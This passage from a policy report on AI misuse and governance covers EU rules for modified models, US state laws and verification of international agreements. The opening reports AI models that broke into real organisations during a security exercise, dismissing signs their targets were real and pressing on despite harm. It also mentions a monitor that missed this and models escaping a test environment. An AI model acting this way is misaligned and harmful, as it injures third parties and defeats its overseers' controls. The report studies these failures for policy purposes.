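Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it withdrew that judgment and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model misread or dismissed signs that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when it could cause harm.

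The faults varied between models:

- When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but treated the company as part of the exercise.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns.

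Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. It was assessing its own products, but it also gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the records and its staff for a separate investigation.

The internet connection gave the models real targets, which turned an exercise that would have harmed nobody into a series of break-ins. It probably did not make the models more skilled, since they used basic means to enter the organisations' systems in the three incidents disclosed in July. The models also ran without filters, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. An inspector could not have learned about the connection or the missing filters from the weights.

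The weights still affected what a model did once a connection existed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

The incidents also show the risk of relying on declarations. Anthropic and Irregular would have declared in good faith that the models had no internet access, and they would have been wrong. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it seven months later. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A rule barring network access would therefore need regular checks of the connections as well as the owner's declaration.

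Monitoring software can also fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Isolation can fail too. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment.

### Attack software and cheap open models

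On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers took agent programs that developers had written for authorised security testing and paired them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

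The NCSC said the programs worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But it also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools they used gave a typical attacker no new capability. The programs were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions might be stealthier. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

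The rise was recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record rate at which companies were repairing their software. The November warning did not count attacks or separate the models' contribution from that of the agent programs. It is good evidence that attackers had adopted the two together, but it doesn't show how much more damage they did as a result.

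### Who can withhold tools and computation

The developer of a hosted model has several ways to limit what users do with it. Most of them disappear when someone downloads the weights:

| Means of control | Hosted closed model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The developer can withhold its own tools, but users can connect the model to theirs | The person running the model decides |
| Running computation | The developer can cap it or charge more | Whoever owns the chips decides |
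| Filters and monitoring | The developer runs them | The person running the model can leave them out |
| Access to the model | The developer can ban a user or withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw the copies |

Even when a developer hosts its model, it doesn't fully control which tools the model can use, because a customer's own agent program can take the model's text and carry out the requests on the customer's computer. The developer may not see the tools, but it sees the text that passes through its servers and can stop serving the customer. Illegal resellers weaken this control by hiding who the customer is.

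A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a customer running a downloaded model, but it would first have to know what the customer was running. Rationing computation would also do little against a single attack. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the three on that test, but an attacker could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

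### Limits defined by training alone

A training-compute threshold classifies a model by how much computation its developer used to train it before release. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) defends such thresholds as a near-term warning indicator, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power and is fairly visible. Daley adds that they cannot permanently replace measuring capability, because running a model for longer can add abilities without another training run.

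Testing a finished model can miss capability that appears only when the model is allowed to use more tokens. Suppose a rule restricts any model that can reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. By UK AISI's rough figures, a tester who allowed 2.5 million tokens per task would find that the model could reliably complete only two-hour tasks, and would pass it. A user who allowed 50 million tokens could get the same weights to complete 14-hour tasks. Checking later that the weights had not changed would not correct the error.

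SALT II dealt with a similar trick by defining a cruise missile's range by its fuel rather than by the length of its test flights. A model has no equivalent of a fixed fuel tank, because its user can keep buying tokens. UK AISI therefore recommends reporting results across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers would also have to repeat the tests as computation gets cheaper and better agent programs appear.

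Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the capability level considered dangerous. In the example, a buffer large enough to cover the increase in budget would put the limit at a little over one hour when testers use 2.5 million tokens. Like the type rule for missiles, the buffer would also restrict models whose owners never intended to use the extra capability, and it would not cover tools built after the tests.

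## Laws on modified and open-weight models

When someone downloads a model and trains it further, the law has to determine whether the result is a new model and who is legally responsible for it. The European Union decides this mainly by how much computation the change took. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computation to count as making a new model, so a person who does it takes on none of a developer's duties.

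### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

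The Act mentions that people may fine-tune one model into another but does not specify when doing so makes them providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission counts it as an indicator of such a change if the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

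Developers don't always share the original figure, so modifiers may not know it. If modifiers can't estimate it either, a fixed number takes its place. That number is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose if it is above 10²³ operations.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered much smaller changes to large models than to small ones. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first. Those who do must document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must meet all the stricter duties.

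If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the only provider. The Commission reasoned that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. A developer also cannot get a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. Like SALT II's type rule, this approach counts what the model could do without its current restraints. For an open model below that class, however, neither the developer nor someone who makes a modification below the threshold has to assess what happens once the refusals are gone.

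Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that under a further test in the Commission's consultation draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if its modification pushed the combined training total past 10²⁵ operations. The final guidelines omit this test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the second company has used 22 percent of the original figure, so the indicative test does not make it a provider.

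The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or later. It also reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The one-third rule was still current in April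 2026, when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) described it as directly relevant to companies that build agents on other developers' models. The fallback numbers may change, because the Commission planned to review its compute thresholds in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### How far fine-tuning falls below the threshold

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is:

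operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, which in some large models are only part of the total.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸, operations. If the model has systemic risk and nobody outside the company can estimate its original training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is more than 500,000 times as much. The modifier would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it. Some of the attacks on refusals described earlier needed only a few dozen examples.

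When the original model's training compute is known, the model's size cancels out, so a modifier exceeds the threshold roughly when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Even the long attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach a third.

Adding ability can take more computation than the formula suggests, because in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate its own attempts at each task. Even so, the rule seems suited to companies that rebuild a model on a large scale and almost irrelevant to people who remove its safeguards.

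A developer can also keep the count low through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, because the Commission does not count the computation that trained the larger model. Hacker and Holweg would presume that the smaller model has inherited the larger one's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. The count also excludes the computation used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on that computation.

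### What open release changes

Under the AI Act, providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, even if they are open-source.

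To qualify, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on without paying. It does not qualify if the licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to negotiate a separate licence. The licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, but this only gives the developer grounds for a complaint against someone who ignores the restriction.

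According to Mayer Brown, the July 2026 changes to European rules banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December to comply. The ban applies to anyone who offers a system for this purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it, and to anyone who uses a system this way. Someone who strips the safeguards from an image model and offers it for making such images is therefore breaking the law, however small the modification. Because the ban does not depend on computation, authorities do not have to measure a training run, though they still have to find the person responsible.

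### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead measure how differently the modified model behaves from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explores this approach. It is an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

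Their preferred method tests both models on tasks of graded difficulty, estimates each model's level in four areas of ability, and adds up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses. In an invented example, a model's levels are 5, 4, 4 and 3, and a long period of further training changes them to 6, 4.5, 5 and 3. The distance between the two models is 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0, or 2.5. The study leaves the threshold to policymakers, but if it were 1, the result would count as a new model.

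Now suppose someone removes the original model's refusals and its levels become 5, 4, 4 and 2.9. The distance is 0.1, so the model counts as unchanged even though it now answers requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they left measuring propensities to future work.

They also considered comparing the two models' answers to the same questions one by one, adjusting for agreement by chance. They thought this less suitable for general-purpose models because the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. That dependence is useful for testing safeguards, because the tester can pick harmful requests. If the original refused 95 of 100 such requests and the modified model answered 99, the two could agree on at most six. A regulator could run this test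 on any published model without knowing how its maker had modified it.

However, the study treats tools, better prompts and the steering of a model's internal signals during use as parts of the surrounding system, not as modifications of the model. Attackers can suppress refusals by steering those signals, so a regulator would have to test the model as people run it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked for indicators that are easier to measure, such as the cost, data or computation behind a modification. They concluded that only experiments could show how well these predict changes in behaviour, because some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same computation. The one-third rule rests on the expectation that computation predicts such changes, and the Commission presents the rule as provisional.

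Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider even after very little training. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and the organisation used too little computation to become a provider, so nobody would have to assess the new risks. Their test could also cover tools, such as a connection to a set of files, which would rarely matter for an ordinary company archive but might for a nuclear regulator's files.

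This describes the risk better than a compute threshold does, but it is harder to enforce. Companies would have to assess even minor changes, while someone who wants a model without refusals is unlikely to scan it for consequences. It would help most against known publishers of modified models, because an authority could hold them to a provider's duties without first proving how much computation they used.

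### American state laws

California came close to making original developers responsible for what others did with their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, as well as their "derivatives", which included copies fine-tuned or combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A modifier would have become responsible instead only after fine-tuning that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The modifier in the example above would have fallen short by a factor of five million.

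Supporters of open models objected that no developer can control what strangers do with published weights. If refusals are as easy to remove as the experiments suggest, reasonable care might have required developers not to publish a sufficiently dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

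The laws that followed mainly concern transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, describes the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers Illinois.

| Law | Status | Main duties | Position of someone who cheaply modifies another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care over the model and its derivatives | No developer's duties; the original developer answers for the derivative |
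| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | Outside the developer's duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Outside, unless the modifier is itself a large developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Presumably outside, since the audits apply to large frontier developers |

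SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the limit by dividing its work into stages. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation. The most natural reading excludes a person who adds a little training to another company's model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

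The California law requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model. The European guidelines instead count later versions from the same provider as the same model, and the provider has to keep its documents and risk assessment up to date.

New York's legislature paid more attention to distillation. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. The $5 million minimum would have excluded most people who modify models, but it could have covered a company that copied a frontier model's abilities for a fraction of the original cost.

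### The House report on Chinese models

In Congress, the debate has been more about where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The chairs consider models harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

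The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also propose systematic testing of Chinese models, an American open-weight programme, and an "AI bill of materials", which would presumably list the models inside a product. These proposals are not law. A separate bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

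A ban on Chinese-developed models would raise the same question as the AI Act's rules for modifiers. If an American company trains a Chinese model on its own data and renames it, someone has to decide whether it is still Chinese. A bill of materials could show which model it was built from, but only if every company involved reported this honestly. The one-third rule would be a poor guide, because the chairs worry about behaviour from a model's original training, which could survive a great deal of further training.

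The chairs also warn about misuse, writing that users could strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) for "a few thousand dollars in compute". They point to breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on such models in federal contracts might protect the government from a compromised supplier, but it would not have stopped that attacker, who needed only a download. The restrictions make more sense for limiting dependence on Chinese suppliers than for preventing misuse.

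### The case for open release

The chairs recognise that open models can be useful. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise. The UK AI Security Institute, which has done much of the testing of open models' risks, calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It credits them with greater transparency, wider testing for flaws and less market concentration.

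Open weights help researchers study tampering. Hossain, Zloczower and their colleagues could measure how safeguards fail because they had the weights. A researcher who rents access to a closed model usually cannot examine its internal signals and may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer replaces the model.

Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. It can keep using the same version even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. A rule that made developers responsible for every later modification could remove these benefits for all users in order to stop a few from misusing the models. The largest companies could best afford to comply with such a rule.

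Defenders of open release also argue that only the risk a new model adds should count. If attackers can already get the same help from a search engine or an older open model, blocking the new one hurts legitimate users and barely slows the attackers. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models. This test is sensible for a single release if the comparison covers what attackers could do after modifying each model.

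But as OpenAI's team warned, each release raises the baseline for the next. The European definition of systemic risk has a similar weakness, because it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. Hacker and Holweg object that a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears, and they want the level to stay fairly stable.

SB 53 partly solves this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model outputs if similar information is already public from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier open model gave it too. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out an attack itself.

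## Proposed AI agreements and what inspectors could see

A government can demand a company's records of its AI work and fine the company for lying, but it cannot do that to a rival government. Most proposals for international AI agreements therefore focus on hardware, namely the specialised chips that train and run large models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training outright above a computation limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only two of those four also cover changes to a finished model. One would ban further training above 10²³ operations, about 17,000 times the computation in the earlier example of a 10-million-token fine-tune. The other would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however little computation it takes. Removing refusals might not require a licence, because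 it barely changes the model's capabilities.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how states could check rules on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. States would declare their large data centres and what each one does. Inspectors would then have four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work happened as described.
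2. Confirm that it obeyed the rules.
3. Check that the declared data centres did no other large job.
4. Check that there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as good as their work on that task. The team describes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

The chips themselves could keep records. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a certificate for every model stating which code and data produced it. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. This layer gives the fullest view of what a chip did, but chip security has a poor track record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.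 Chips with hardware flaws might need replacing, which could cost $120 billion for four million chips.

Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Both governments could examine the taps beforehand and fit them to existing equipment. But engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware that carries traffic between chips to capture all of it. Inspectors couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

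Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would re-run random segments of the declared training on computers they trusted, then compare the total declared computation with an estimate based on the power readings. If they could account for the work of a data centre that performed 10²⁴ operations to within 1 percent, 10²² operations could still go unexplained, enough for about 1,700 fine-tunes like the one in the example.

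The other three layers depend on people. A whistleblower programme would offer employees rewards, anonymity and regular meetings with inspectors. American financial regulators run a similar programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Large AI projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini.

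Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, though success depends on how well people lie. National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other state's consent, but third countries would struggle to check their evidence. All of these methods will become weaker if AI systems replace the engineers who might have talked.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but many of the answers involve equipment that nobody has built or tested. They expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until this equipment is built and tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

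### What is possible now and what needs new equipment

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. It found that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, because the members would run the institution together. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check even then, because armies are unlikely to let rivals examine the weapons.

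Harack and colleagues' plan for data centres requires new, simple verification hardware inside each one. It also requires a new, separate data centre that both sides have checked, where they can run tests on secret material without exposing it. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly.

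*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use, and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. This delay is one reason to prefer separate devices that work with existing chips.

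Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed such a device. It would sit on every data link between a data centre and the outside world, and work as follows:

1. The device rewrites the parts of each message, such as its timing and addressing details, in which an operator could hide information.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
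3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work.

The operator can read everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. The team thinks a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The chance of catching a false record rises with the number of random checks, but these checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent.

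The device cannot prevent secret work inside the data centre, but it makes the results hard to get out unnoticed. It also has no effect on data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

### Hidden data centres and small computers

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden computing the weakest point of the agreements they studied. They measure a site's computing power in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling plant looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. A site equivalent to 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

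In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was too small to establish the exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test did not account for concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could perhaps hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Tracking chips from the factory would help, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They did not consider the graphics chips in consumer computers, some of which can run and modify smaller models.

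*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes clusters of fewer than eight H100s as "effectively undetectable". Many fine-tuning runs need less hardware than that, and even the long attack on the models trained without biology data used only two high-end chips. Many downloaded models would run on a similar machine, though the largest might need more.

Baker and colleagues judged how well their layers might detect small-scale use. The other entries in the table below are inferences from how each measure works.

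| Measure | Large training run | Small fine-tune | Copied set of weights | Downloaded model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by the chips | Yes, on declared chips with sound security | Possibly, on the same chips | Possibly, if only monitored chips can decrypt the weights | No, on ordinary chips |
| Network taps | Yes, in declared data centres | Possibly, if the taps cover traffic between chips | Possibly, if the copy leaves over a tapped link | No |
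| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Yes, in declared data centres | Unlikely, because it fits within the margin of error | No | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Probably, since hundreds of people may know | Unlikely, since one person can do it | Only if someone knows and talks | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Probably | Unlikely | Possibly, if the theft leaves traces | Only if the user is already a suspect |
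| Satellite images | Show a large site but not what it computes | No | No | No |
| Tracking of chips | Shows where large numbers of chips went | No | No | No |

The measures work well together against a large training run, because a state would have to defeat most of them at once. Adding more of the same measures does little to address the case in the last column, because someone running a downloaded model at home uses no declared data centre and needs no accomplices.

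Scher lists 28 possible measures, one of which could restrict modified models. Chips would run only models on an approved list, so a fine-tuned copy would not work unless it was approved too. An exact copy of an approved model would still run, even if it was stolen. The rule would also not affect older chips, and it would give whoever kept the list a great deal of power over what everyone else could do.

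### Proofs that a model has changed only a little

An agreement could let companies adapt an approved model, as long as they prove that the new version stays close to the original. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, developed proofs of this kind. If W₀ is the original set of weights and W* is the fine-tuned set, the change is:

Δ = W* − W₀

A rule can limit Δ by capping its size, the number of individual weights that differ, or its rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. In a table of changes with rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. A common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little computing power produces low-rank changes by design.

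The proof that only a few weights have changed works like this:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to each set of weights. The commitments reveal nothing about the weights, but they prevent the company from substituting different ones later.
2. It commits in the same way to a list of the weights it changed and by how much.
3. The inspector picks a random multiplier for every weight in the model.
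4. The company multiplies each listed change by its multiplier and adds up the results. It then proves that this sum equals the difference between the same kind of sum for W* and for W₀.

Suppose a model has three weights, 2, 5 and 1, and the company changes them to 2, 6 and 4. It admits only to increasing the second weight by 1. The inspector's multipliers are 7, 3 and 4, so the sum is 33 for the original model and 48 for the new one, a difference of 15. The admitted change accounts for only 3 of that, so the proof fails. The company could not have planned around this, because it did not know the multipliers when it made its list.

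For a model with 7 billion weights, the full proof took 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end chip and about a third of a second to check. The inspector never saw the weights. Shang and Chen say that producing proofs for models with 70 billion weights or more is still an engineering challenge.

The larger problem is that a small change in the weights may not mean a small change in danger. Shang and Chen argue that removing safeguards usually takes a larger or more complex change than ordinary fine-tuning, so a limit would catch many attacks. But they concede that a small change can affect behaviour disproportionately. They tested whether the proofs caught changes that broke the limits, but not whether models within the limits were safe.

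The earlier evidence on refusals gives reason to doubt that they would be. If safety training changes the weights only slightly, a slight change may also be enough to undo it. An edit that suppresses one internal signal could be simple enough to pass a limit on rank.

A small change can also reverse a model's decision to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal danger score exceeds 0.50, and a request scores 0.51. A change that lowers the score by 0.02 would make the model comply fully. But a company that retrains a model thoroughly for a new language might break every limit without making it more dangerous. No experiment has measured how danger varies with the size of Δ across many models, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that inspectors should test a model's behaviour even when Δ is small.

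The proofs would still help when a company rents out a modified model and its customers want to know that nobody has rewritten large parts of it. Any limit would have to apply to the total change since the original model, because ten successive changes of rank 8 can add up to a change of rank 80. Someone who modifies a downloaded model in private has no reason to produce a proof.

### Keeping the weights in custody

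If the weights never leave a secure data centre, users cannot modify them in private. Developers of closed models already keep their weights this way, and an international body could do the same. Whoever holds the weights could also fine-tune the model for a customer and test the result before anyone used it.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued for a system like this in a 2023 CyberScoop article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Governments would control where advanced chips went, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trained the most capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful purposes. "If you want to access the model to do scientific discovery, that's available," Scharre said, but using it to make biological weapons would not be allowed. This resembles the bargain behind the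 International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with nuclear medicine and power if they promise not to build a bomb.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, doubted that the bargain would work for AI. Nuclear power requires capital and expertise that many countries lack, whereas companies already sell AI widely. The reward for joining has probably shrunk since then. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, much of what the custodian can offer is access to models that are a few months ahead.

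Theft is another weakness, as Scharre acknowledged: "All it takes is one person to leak the model". Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only other monitored chips can decrypt them. A thief would then also have to steal the key or break a chip's security. That could protect future models, but not those already published.

Custody also gives the custodian power over everyone else. The custodian could cut off a rival state, raise prices or read what users ask, so users would lose the independence and privacy that open weights provide. Baker and colleagues warn that verification itself could centralise information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Requiring joint approval would make abuse harder but would also let one state block action against an ally.

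### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring could make an AI agreement harder to reach. The argument begins with the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could check doubtful cases, but they might also learn secrets unrelated to testing. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

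Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask for lists of chips, records of how heavily the chips were used and data about network traffic. The same information could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI analysis would reveal more from the records, including old ones.

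A state that fears spying will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then call the doubt unacceptable and demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

There is no AI agreement to test this argument on, but the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk fits part of it. Soviet officials still feared the machine would reveal their missile's secrets after both governments had agreed to limit the image, but the two sides settled within weeks. Daley recommends similar limits, with a way for the inspected side to confirm what information leaves the site. The device that sends only hashes is an attempt to do this, although the number of hashes might still reveal how busy the data centre was. Daley says nobody has shown such a system can withstand a hostile state.

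Governments would also have to settle what counts as adequate verification. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point out that nobody can find an eight-chip cluster. That is a strong objection to a ban on fine-tuning but a weak one to a limit on training runs that need thousands of chips. Daley wants the countries to test monitoring methods together before they take firm positions. A scientific group did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades.

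The choice of inspectors could reduce some of the political conflict, because a rival finds it harder to dismiss findings as political when the inspectors come from an international organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined data on 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation about 47 percent of the time.

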